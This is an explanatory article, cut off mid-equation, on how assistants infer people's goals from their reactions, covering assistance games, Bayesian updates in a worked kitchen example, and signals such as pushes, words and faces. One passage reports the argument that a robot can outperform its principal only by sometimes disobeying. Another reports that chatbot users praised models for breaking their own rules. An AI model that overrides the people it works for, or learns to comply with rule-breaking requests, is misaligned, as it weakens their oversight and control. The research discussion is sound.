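# How assistants correct inferred goals from people's reactions, and how the feedback loop goes wrong

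## What the loop is, with a household example

An assistant, whether a program or a robot, often has to act for a person who has not told it exactly what she wants. It can guess her goal, act on the guess, and treat what she does next as evidence about whether the guess was right. Researchers in robotics and AI safety have worked on the mathematics of this for a little over ten years, partly because few people will write out a specification before asking for help, and partly for safety, because a machine that accounts for the possibility that it misunderstood has a reason to accept correction. But the same procedure can also strengthen a mistaken guess.

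The procedure is a loop with four steps:

1. Infer a goal. The assistant gives a probability to each goal the person might have. These probabilities together are the *inferred goal*.
2. Act on it, choosing whatever looks best given those probabilities.
3. Observe the reaction. A *reaction* is anything the person does afterwards that may bear on the goal, and saying nothing counts. If she changes or undoes what the assistant did, for instance by putting a vase back where it stood, the reaction is a *correction*.
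4. Revise. The assistant raises the probability of the goals under which that reaction was likely, lowers the others, and starts again.

The revision depends on an assumption about how likely each reaction would be if the person had each candidate goal. This assumption is the *reaction model* (often called a "human model" in the literature). Without one, an assistant could record that a person frowned but could not conclude anything from it.

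### Why assistants infer goals at all

People leave most of what they want unsaid, and machines can follow the rest very literally, so the simpler approach of stating a goal and letting the machine pursue it can fail. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. Nobody told the robot to leave the dirt in the bag, because a human cleaner wouldn't need that instruction.

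One can patch the vacuum robot's reward once the flaw is visible, but it is more doubtful that patching works in general. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete description of a person's preferences eventually makes that person arbitrarily worse off. Whatever the description omits draws on the same time, money or space as what it includes, so a strong optimiser keeps taking resources from the omitted things to get a little more of the listed ones. Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system that maximises engagement and ends up promoting polarising or addictive material. A more capable optimiser makes this worse because it finds more ways to meet the stated goal without meeting the intended one.

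He proposes a system that stays uncertain about the intended goal and takes that uncertainty into account when it acts. Inference has drawbacks too. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot that takes orders can outperform the person giving them only by sometimes disobeying, so she has to accept some disobedience to benefit. The robot will also keep making mistakes indefinitely if its model of her preferences omits something she cares about. The case for inferring goals is therefore that it improves on using instructions alone, since instructions are reliably incomplete and an inferred goal can at least change when it turns out to be wrong.

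### The assistance game

The standard formal model of the situation is the *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced their version as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell describes CIRL as the simplest member of a broader class of assistance games, whereas *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as names for one framework.

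In symbols, the world is in some state s. The person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant an action aᴿ (H for human, R for robot), and both receive the same reward:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The parameter θ (theta) encodes what the person wants, and might be as simple as a single number or as elaborate as a house plan. At the start, the starting state s and θ are drawn at random from a prior distribution that both players know, but only the person sees θ. In each round both players act, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to a new state. Both try to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less if the designer sets a discount factor below 1.

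Since the assistant cannot see θ, it represents the inferred goal as a belief b(θ), which gives a probability for each value θ might take. The assistant's strategy takes only states and actions as input, not the reward, so nearly everything it learns about θ comes from what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which behaviour depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, which supports using the four-step loop. The assistant can therefore use each reaction to update b(θ) and then forget the reaction, without needing a record of past evenings. They also point out that because the reward is shared, the person has an incentive to teach and the assistant has an incentive to learn, even though neither is a separate objective.

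*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that how much an action changes the assistant's belief depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action itself. The assistant learns something from an objection only because she would probably have kept quiet if she had wanted something else. The reaction model therefore has to include what she would have done under the other goals.

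Solving the game is much harder than writing it down. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated version in which the person and the assistant both learn as they go. They give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe are different are in fact the same. These are worst-case guarantees, and practical systems can do better on the cases that come up.

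The most persuasive practical demonstration so far is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had handled fewer than twenty candidate goals, and *AssistanceZero* built an assistance game with more than 10^400. A player builds a house in a Minecraft-like world from a blueprint, θ, that the assistant cannot see. A neural network predicts how probable each type of block is at each position in the grid, and training uses a search over possible moves to work out which actions are best given those predictions. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high. The player broke one surplus block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest.

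Laidlaw and colleagues then had people build the same house alone and with different helpers. People needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than alone, and they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is evidence that the loop can work with people and with a huge number of possible goals. But Minecraft is an easy setting in one respect, because the researchers draw the blueprint themselves during training, so a program can score every block as right (+1) or wrong (−1). Researchers have no such record of a real person's θ to train an assistant on.

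### Why watching is not enough

An assistant could also try to learn what someone wants only by watching her. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring, from a record of her behaviour, the reward she seems to be pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee to explain why they found this insufficient.

A robot watches a person make coffee every morning and correctly infers that coffee is rewarding. If it adopts that reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell extends the example to the whole morning routine, with a robot that washes its own face and then looks for something to drink. The person would like the robot to have the coffee ready while she washes her face. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of serving the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and letting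 it learn what that reward is by observation.

The other, more fundamental objection is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently for her own purposes, as though nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare supplies are and explain what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate. The robot might ask about the button with the picture of steam on it, or make a cup to see whether she likes it, even if its first attempts are bad. None of this fits a model in which the robot only watches. In such a model, the robot never learns what she thinks of the coffee it makes.

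Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small numerical example in which a person benefits from teaching a robot what she wants. The two make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items first. The robot sees what she made, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that took this simply as a preference for staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains about 4 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly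 0.5.

The same team ran simulations of a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. Demonstrations designed to inform the robot left it with a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible. The "person" in these simulations was an algorithm, so the result shows that teaching would help the robot, but not how much real people teach in this way. The result still matters for anyone who designs a reaction model, because a person who knows that the assistant is learning from her may object more firmly than the mistake deserves, to make sure it learns.

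### The papers on the kitchen table

A household case small enough to work by hand shows what happens inside the revision step. All of its numbers are invented.

A home assistant finds papers on the kitchen table each evening. It assigns a 60% probability to "she wants the table cleared" and 40% to "she wants the papers left". If it clears papers she wanted left, she objects only 40% of the time, since she may be tired or not notice until later. If she wanted the table cleared, she still objects 5% of the time, for example because the assistant put the papers in an odd place. Clearing the table scores +1 if she wanted it cleared and −1 if she didn't. Leaving the papers scores 0 and draws no reaction either way, so the assistant learns nothing on those evenings.

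Home robots that could do this job are few and limited in 2026. AP reported in June that helpful, lifelike ones were "still mostly a pipe dream". The robot maker Figure claims that its humanoids completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Software assistants, however, already learn from reactions at scale. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding assistant that its maker updates from users' responses as often as every five hours.

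In the assistance game's terms, θ has two possible values, "cleared" and "left", with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under b. The 40% and 5% objection rates are the reaction model. The example is simpler than the full game because she objects at fixed rates and doesn't plan her objections to teach the assistant. Her goal also stays the same from one evening to the next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the person's preference change between rounds, which is more realistic for someone who wants her papers left out only at tax time. Their assistant also sees the reward after every round, while the kitchen assistant sees only her reactions. If it could see its reward of +1 or −1, it would know her goal after clearing the table once.

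On the first evening, clearing the table has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2. Leaving the papers has a value of 0, so the assistant clears the table. What should it believe after seeing her reaction?

Imagine 1,000 such kitchens, in which the assistant's 60% is accurate: 600 of the people want the table cleared and 400 want the papers left. The assistant clears all 1,000 tables. The reaction model then gives these counts:

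| | Objects | Says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the table cleared | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Wants the papers left | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

If she says nothing, hers is one of the 810 kitchens where the person stays silent. In 570 of those, the person wanted the table cleared, so the probability that she wanted it cleared becomes 570/810, or about 70%. If she objects, hers is one of the other 190. In only 30 of those did the person want the table cleared, so the probability falls to 30/190, or about 16%.

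This is Bayes' rule. In general form, the new belief in a goal is the old belief multiplied by the probability of the observed reaction under that goal, divided by the overall probability of that reaction:

new b(θ) = P(reaction | θ) × b(θ) / P(reaction)

The vertical bar means "given". The new probability is 0.95 × 0.6 / 0.81 ≈ 0.70 after silence and 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.19 ≈ 0.16 after an objection. The divisor is the total probability of the reaction across both goals, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

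Silence is therefore evidence that she wanted the table cleared, because it is more probable if she wanted that (95%) than if she wanted the papers left (60%). The evidence is weak because most people who wanted their papers left also say nothing. The ratio of the two probabilities measures its strength, and each silence multiplies the odds in favour of "cleared" by 95/60, or about 1.6. An objection is eight times as probable under "left" as under "cleared", so it divides those odds by 8. Her reactions on different evenings are independent given her goal, so these factors multiply, and it takes between four and five silent evenings to balance one objection.

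These weights depend only on the reaction model. If she objected every time the assistant wrongly moved her papers, one silent evening would show that she wanted them cleared. If she objected 5% of the time regardless of what she wanted, neither silence nor an objection would change the belief from 60%.

The assistant then uses its revised belief to decide what to do next. At 70%, the expected value of clearing rises from +0.2 to about +0.4, so the assistant clears the table again the following evening. At 16%, the expected value is about −0.7, so it leaves the papers alone. Either choice is right given what the assistant knows, but may still be wrong for her. Of the 400 people who wanted their papers left, 240 said nothing. In those 240 cases, the assistant calculated correctly but moved the inferred goal further from what the person wants, which is called *drift*.

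## Choosing which reactions to watch

Some of the 240 people who wanted their papers left on the table but didn't say so would have frowned. Others might have fetched the papers an hour later and put them back. An assistant that noticed either reaction could have corrected its mistake, so a designer has to choose what the assistant watches before working out how it should revise its beliefs.

Some reactions reveal more than others. A frown shows at most that something is wrong. Saying "Not the papers!" identifies the mistake, and putting the papers back on the table shows what the person wanted instead. A person gives *explicit feedback* to inform the assistant, whereas *implicit feedback*, such as a frown, comes without that purpose. Explicit feedback tends to be clearer but takes effort. Implicit feedback takes no effort from the person, but the assistant may need a camera pointed at her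 to receive it.

### Pushing back and putting back

Physical corrections are often the most informative reactions. Someone who takes hold of a robot's arm and guides it elsewhere shows that its plan was wrong and roughly what a better one would be. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) write in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that earlier work mostly treats the correction either as a demonstration to copy or as a preference for the corrected movement over the original. The second reading is more cautious, because a person who pushes the arm away from a glass wants it further from the glass but hasn't necessarily picked the best path.

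The assistant gets similar information when she undoes its work. It can detect this without watching her, by checking whether the table is still the way it left it. In a kitchen, an undo is harder to interpret than the broken block in *AssistanceZero*. She may have fetched the papers to fill in a form and still want the table clear tomorrow, or someone else may have put them on the table.

Physical corrections are noisy too. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent. Physical corrections also take the most effort of any reaction, because the person has to do part of the job she wanted to hand over.

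### The moment of an intervention

When someone intervenes can matter as well as how. If the person in the kitchen objects while the assistant is still lifting the papers, she can't be complaining about where it put them, so an early objection is stronger evidence than a later one that she wants them left where they were.

Wang and colleagues used recordings of 120 people from a university community to test whether a robot could infer a goal from timing. Each person spent an hour supervising a robot arm as it tried to put blocks into holes of the same colour. The arm made 64 attempts per session, and people could grab it whenever they liked. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn a bonus for its successes. In fact, the arm followed paths planned in advance, some of them aimed at the wrong hole or slightly off the right one, and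 everyone received the full bonus. The recordings contain 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections.

The first of the inference's two parts is a reaction model for timing. A neural network takes the planned path ξ and a candidate goal g, and computes seven features of the motion at each moment, including how directly the arm is heading for g and how steadily it is moving. From these it predicts the probability that a person has intervened by that moment. The increase from one moment to the next gives P(t | g, ξ), the probability of an intervention at time t. If all goals start out equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each goal proportional to P(t | g, ξ). So if the arm was approaching a hole well when the person grabbed the arm, that hole becomes less likely to be the one she wanted.

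The second part uses place. From where she takes hold and which way she first pushes, another network predicts where she will let go, and the researchers compare that point with how people's release points usually scatter around a goal. They combine the two sources with a weight α:

P(g | timing, place) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)^α × P(place | g)^(1−α)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The researchers set α to 0.8, which gives timing the larger exponent. Multiplying the sources assumes they are independent given the goal and the planned path. Timing was almost uncorrelated with horizontal position, but it correlated at −0.6 with the height at which people took hold. The researchers regard this second correlation as unimportant because the goals differ mainly in horizontal position.

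For corrections that began within the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, the combined estimate came significantly closer to the true distribution of successful positions than timing or place alone. When the researchers included corrections from the very end of the path, the combined estimate did worse than place alone. Adding timing to the position where the person let go didn't improve the estimate either, because people usually released the arm very close to the hole.

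With timing, then, a robot can guess earlier and could start helping as soon as someone touches it. It may not get this chance often, because many participants waited until the end of the movement to step in. The analysis used only recordings, and no robot acted on the earlier guesses.

A common assumption in reaction models is that people become exponentially more likely to intervene as a robot's behaviour gets less efficient. The timing network predicted interventions better with all seven features than with efficiency alone, which suggests that people also respond to other aspects of how a robot moves.

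### Silence from someone who could have spoken

Silence costs the person nothing and is available every evening, but it only means something if she could have objected. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a model that makes the condition explicit. The person compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do, and intervenes when the difference is worth the trouble. Leaving out the averaging over possible actions, the model is:

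P(intervene) = Φ(value of her action − value of the robot's expected action − c)

Here c is the physical or mental effort of intervening, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If c is large, the person will let small mistakes pass. Silence from someone who is present and able to step in is then mild approval, meaning only that the robot's behaviour seemed acceptable given the effort of changing it. Silence also depends on what the person expects, since someone who wrongly expects the robot to stop by itself will stay quiet too.

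In the kitchen example, suppose the assistant knows that she went to bed without looking at the table. She would have said nothing whatever she wanted, so the assistant's belief that she wants the table cleared should stay at 60%. If the assistant counted five such evenings as ordinary silences, its belief would rise to about 94%, even though she hadn't seen the table on any of them. An assistant that learns from silence therefore needs a way to tell whether the person noticed what it did, and that may require more watching.

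### Objections in words

With very little effort, a person can say both what is wrong and what would be right. Bıyık gives the example of telling a robot to cut the künefe (a cheese pastry) in larger slices. Learning from such comments took almost half as much time as learning from choices between pairs of robot behaviours, because the person had to watch only one behaviour before responding. What the person chooses to comment on is also informative. If she mentions the slices but not the syrup, the syrup was probably fine.

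Text assistants receive objections like this constantly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations with chatbots. Some came from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly try out and compare models, and others from WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks. The researchers counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback:

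- rephrasing the request
- saying that the answer was wrong
- saying how to correct it
- asking for something that was missing

Users' reactions are sometimes called implicit feedback because they come up in ordinary conversation, although a user who writes "that's wrong, use metres" clearly means to inform the assistant.

Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, it appeared in 24 of 25 messages in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat. Praise was rare. The LMSYS figures probably overstate how common feedback is, because the researchers reused conversations that an earlier team had identified as containing it. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but a small one. People who get what they want from the first answer may leave, in which case long conversations over-represent those where the first answer fell short.

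Rephrasing is the least informative of the four kinds of negative feedback. It suggests that the answer wasn't what the user wanted, but the assistant has to compare the two wordings to work out why. It can also be hard to distinguish from a new request. Two human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and less well on which kind it was, at 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated language model, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

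Feedback can mislead a system even when it is detected correctly. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Many LMSYS users were trying to get a model to break its own rules, and they praised it when it complied. A system that treats praise as a sign of a good answer would learn to comply with such requests more often. Negative feedback can also mislead, because in LMSYS it tended to follow poorer requests, so the request may be partly to blame.

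The researchers then tested whether the content of negative feedback helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint in view and once from the original request alone, and trained smaller models on each set. With WildChat data, a model called Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on a benchmark of 80 short questions when its training answers took the complaints into account, and 6.38 when they didn't. On a benchmark of longer and more complex tasks, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. It had scored 26.0 on that benchmark before this training, so the complaints seem to have made it worse at those tasks. One explanation the researchers offer is that the harder tasks come with clear instructions, which a model may follow less closely once it has learned to guess at unspoken wishes.

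Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, largely blame how researchers evaluate the results. They deliberately damaged good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones, and asked two models to improve them with and without feedback. The larger model repaired 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the smaller one repaired 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. On 1,000 real complaints, the larger model's rates were 89% with feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model's were 53% and 26%.

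But when another language model compared the two versions of each answer, it often missed the fix. In real cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, it preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

The results on damaged answers are convincing, since the researchers knew exactly what was wrong, but those on real complaints are less so. A language model judged whether each new answer had dealt with the real complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the damaged answers).

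The two papers conflict less once we consider whom the feedback is meant to help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the model judged that only 47.9% should. Much of the rest was personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. That remark is noise when training one model for everybody, but an assistant needs it to work out what this user wants for dinner.

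### Faces and bodies

Facial reactions are an appealing source of feedback because people produce them without being asked. The most thorough early attempt to learn from them is *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers filmed 17 people, mostly computer science students aged 18 to 28, as they watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and gained or lost money according to its score.

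The payments gave participants a reason to want what the score measured, so the researchers knew the true value of each event people reacted to. They deliberately made the taxi drive badly, and it was as likely to head for roadblocks or parked cars as for passengers. They told participants only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes".

Before training anything, the six authors checked whether humans could interpret the recordings. They watched the faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three objects by value. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for a reversed ranking. The average score was 0.21. The best author scored 0.57, the only result significantly better than chance, and one scored below zero. This suggests that the faces contained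 usable information, but most of the authors were bad at using it.

The researchers then trained a neural network on the same problem:

1. Standard face-tracking software measured the movements of facial muscles and the position of the head in each video frame. A frequency analysis of the head movements picked out nods and shakes.
2. The network took these measurements over a short window after each event and estimated the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. It learned from the known scores, with gestures that two of the authors had labelled by hand as extra guidance.
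3. To infer what the person wanted, the program considered every possible ranking of the objects and shifted probability towards those that fitted the network's estimates, much as the kitchen assistant does with objections.

The network never received any information about the taxi or the grid, so the researchers could try it on a different task.

On new recordings of the same participants, the system ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 without the labelled gestures). In a live test, ten new people watched a taxi that changed its behaviour in response to their faces. Nine of the ten sessions scored better than random driving, and in seven the system ended up assigning the most probability to rankings that lead to the best behaviour. The live test was informal because the pandemic meant it had to take place at home with unpaid friends.

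For the third test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans in a recycling bin. After averaging over participants, the program ranked eight arm movements with a τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034). Averaging removes much of the noise in individual reactions, but a home assistant usually has only one or two people to observe.

In the recordings, frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, but smiles, a large share of all the gestures, did not tend to follow either. Reactions to the small loss and the large one looked much alike, so a frown shows that something went wrong but not how badly. When Cui and colleagues reran the inference from six different starting beliefs, it reached the correct ranking from only four.

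An earlier study, *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), gave reasons to be careful with smiles. The researchers had 11 people teach a small humanoid robot the "Hokey Pokey", a children's dance, and programmed the robot to make a mistake. Each time the robot performed the moves for one limb, people frowned 0.53 times on average if it got them wrong and 0.21 times if it got them right. They shook their heads 0.21 times on average during mistakes and 0.01 times otherwise. But smiles and nods were also about twice as frequent during mistakes, perhaps because some people found the first mistake funny. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had so few participants.

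The participants in that study averaged about 32 visible reactions each, but the number varied widely. One person produced more than twice the average, and three produced hardly any, even when they noticed mistakes. Another participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then told the robot that it had danced correctly.

More recent work has improved the sensing and used it in working robots. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a camera worn around the neck to film the face from below the chin. One model reconstructs facial expression and head movement from the video, and a second uses them to detect robot errors. The system outperformed detectors based on ordinary video or on OpenFace, the face-tracking software used in EMPATHIC. It generalised especially well to new data from people it had already learned from, which is encouraging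 for a personal assistant but less so for one new to a home.

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a complete system in which a robot arm detects errors from the user's facial movements or spoken reactions, lets the user report errors aloud, and then tries to recover. Combining reaction detection with spoken reports is sensible because a user whose face shows no reaction can still report an error.

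In the kitchen example, a frown would be weak evidence that the person wanted her papers left alone. Suppose that on silent evenings 40% of the people who wanted their papers left frown, and so do 20% of the people who wanted the table cleared, because people frown at their phones too. After one silent evening with a frown, the assistant would put the probability of "cleared" at 54%, compared with 70% without a camera, and would still clear the table the next evening. After a second, the probability would fall to about 48%, and the assistant would leave the papers alone. Weak signals like this can correct a mistake as they accumulate, provided they are independent. If she frowns a lot anyway, the second frown adds very little evidence.

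### What watching costs people

With the kitchen camera, the assistant also treats a calm face as evidence. Silence without a frown raises the probability of "cleared" to 76%, compared with 70% for silence alone. If someone wants her papers left but says nothing and never frowns, each such evening multiplies the odds in favour of "cleared" by about 2.1 with the camera, instead of 1.6 without it. The assistant moves towards the wrong conclusion faster because its reaction model assumes that she would have frowned.

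This makes it risky to learn from expressive people and apply the result to everyone. The EMPATHIC participants were young and mostly studied the same subject. Hayes and colleagues point out that the meaning of nodding and head-shaking varies between cultures. Cui and colleagues warn that their method may work better for some populations than for others, and suggest training it on the individual user. That would help with unusual expressions, but it can't help much with someone who shows almost nothing. The assistant would do better to ignore that person's face altogether.

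Consent is harder to get at home than in a laboratory. Cui and colleagues filmed people alone in a room, with their consent, and debriefed them afterwards. The system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* uses a microphone and two cameras placed so that the user is always in view. In a kitchen, they would also record children and guests, who may never have agreed to it. The neck-worn camera points at its wearer, so it should record other people less, but the user has to put it on. Cui and colleagues also worry that companies could secretly record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages to make the messages more persuasive. Typed feedback avoids cameras, but conversation logs can also contain private information.

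Honest consent also conflicts with natural reactions. The EMPATHIC participants in the laboratory didn't know what the researchers would do with their reactions, and the dance teachers thought the study was about how well people can teach robots. A company selling a home assistant would have to tell its customers that the assistant interprets their faces, and they might then pull faces on purpose or stop reacting. The results of these studies may therefore not apply to customers who know how their reactions are used.

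A good starting point for a designer is reactions that the assistant can detect without filming anyone's face. Sensors in a robot's joints can register a push, the robot can look at the table to see whether the papers are back, and the assistant receives typed objections anyway. These reactions are also the most likely to show what the right action would be. Facial expressions are more useful as a hint that something may be wrong, when the person has agreed to be filmed and the assistant has had time to learn their expressions.

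| Signal | What it can reveal | Main sources of noise | Effort and intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical correction | That something is wrong and roughly what would be right | Unnecessary corrections; a push away from a problem may not show the best alternative | High effort; needs only sensors in the robot |
| Undoing the work | What state she wanted restored | Other reasons for moving things; other people in the home | High effort; the assistant must check the objects, not the person |
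| Spoken or typed objection | Anything from "wrong" to exactly what would be right | Praise for bad behaviour; complaints about an unclear request | Low effort; speech needs a microphone, and text leaves a log |
| Rephrased request | That the answer probably missed, and sometimes how | Hard to distinguish from a new request | Low effort; leaves a log |
| Timing of an intervention | Which part of the behaviour prompted it, and an early hint of the goal | People often wait until the end | No extra effort; needs a record of the robot's movements |
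| Face and body | That something may be wrong, but rarely what | Ambiguous smiles; large differences between people; reactions to other things | No effort; usually needs a camera on the person, and may capture bystanders |
| Silence | Mild approval, if she noticed and could have objected | Tiredness, absence, or an objection not worth the trouble | No effort; checking whether she noticed may require more watching |

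## Turning a reaction into a revised goal

The kitchen assistant's reaction model consists of two invented objection rates, 40% and 5%. No designer can list such a rate for every push, remark and undo under every goal a person might have. Most researchers instead derive the rates from the general assumption that the better an action serves a person's goal, the more likely she is to take it.

### The noisily rational person

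The usual version of this assumption makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

To turn this into probabilities, the assistant computes the exponential for each action the person could take and divides each result by the total. The number β (beta) sets how reliably she picks good actions. When β is zero, she is equally likely to take any action, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her goal. As β grows, she picks the best action more often, and in the limit she always picks it, choosing at random if several tie. In between, she mostly acts sensibly and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Researchers call such a person *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*.

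The kitchen rates fit this pattern. Suppose staying silent has a value of 0, while objecting has a value of −0.4 if she wanted her papers left, because getting them back isn't quite worth the fuss, and −2.9 if she wanted the table cleared. With β at 1, exp(−0.4) is 0.67 and exp(0) is 1, so if she wanted her papers left, she objects with probability 0.67/1.67, or 40%. The same calculation gives 5% if she wanted the table cleared.

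If β were 3, those rates would fall to 23% and about 0.02%. Objections would be rarer, but a single one would cut the assistant's belief in "cleared" from 60% to about 0.1%, because someone who wanted the table cleared would almost never object. An assistant that sets β too high will therefore overreact to a stray remark. (Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the values, so some papers leave β out and let the size of the values do its job.)

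No setting of β helps much when the same action is best under two different goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. Once two blocks are in place, putting the next one at the side is the only good move for shape A, while the side and the top are equally good for shape B. Even a perfectly rational person is therefore only twice as likely to choose the side when she wants A as when she wants B. If the robot begins with a 25% belief in A, choosing the side raises it to at most 40%, so the robot completes B. The robot also completes B if she puts her block on top, so she has no way to get shape A.

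A robot can avoid this problem by assuming that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted B, she could have made that clear by putting her block on top, so a block at the side is clear evidence that she wants A. Critics have objected that such a robot will misunderstand people who aren't trying to teach it anything. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that these people still gain control over the outcome, because the robot responds more strongly to whatever they do.

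### A push as evidence

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, applied the noisily rational model to a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm holds the mug too high, or at an angle that will spill the coffee, so the person pushes the arm. Conventional controllers treat her push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned path, and she has to keep pushing. Losey and colleagues wanted the arm to work out from the push what was wrong with its plan.

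They describe what she wants as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of the motion such as the mug's height, its tilt or its distance from her:

reward = θ · φ − λ × (force of her push)²

φ (phi) is the list of features, each scaled between 0 and 1, and θ is the list of their weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The λ term represents her preference for not having to push at all. The robot knows the features but not the weights, so inferring her goal means inferring the weights.

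Her push is evidence about her weights, θ. For any candidate θ, the robot can in principle calculate how well the task would go if it moved the way she is pushing it and then did everything right. Under the exponential rule, a better outcome makes the push more likely. A downward push is likely if she gives closeness to the table a large weight, and much less likely if she doesn't care about height. The conventional controller in effect sets β to zero.

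Written out in full, the robot's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a decision problem in which part of the situation stays hidden, and the decision-maker acts on probabilities about it. The hidden part here is θ, and the pushes are the observations. A complete solution would tell the robot how best to respond to every possible push. But an arm with seven joints has 14 positions and velocities to keep track of before the weights come in, and it has to respond while the person is still holding it. Losey and colleagues made the problem small enough with three simplifications:

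1. **Plan as though the uncertainty is about to end.** The robot assumes that it will know θ at the next moment. This separates working out what she wants from deciding how to move, but it also means that the robot never moves in order to find something out.
2. **Keep one best guess.** Instead of a probability for every possible set of weights, the robot stores only the most probable set.
3. **Plan whole paths.** The robot doesn't compute a rule for every situation it could end up in. It plans one path from start to finish, follows it while yielding to pushes, and plans again whenever the weights change.

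A robot that stores a single guess, with no probabilities, can't tell a confident guess from a shaky one, which makes it hard to decide when to ask. The shortcuts seem to make its movement only slightly worse, though. In a simulation small enough to keep the full set of probabilities, the robot's regret (its shortfall from the best possible performance) was 0.55 on a normalised scale with the probabilities and 0.62 without them.

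### One update by hand

A push happens at one moment, but the weights describe the whole path. The robot therefore begins by estimating the path she would have preferred, which Losey and colleagues call the *intended trajectory*. It takes its planned path and bends it in the direction of the push. The ends stay fixed and the change spreads smoothly to neighbouring points, as when someone plucks an elastic band:

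ξ_h = ξ_r + μ A⁻¹ U_h

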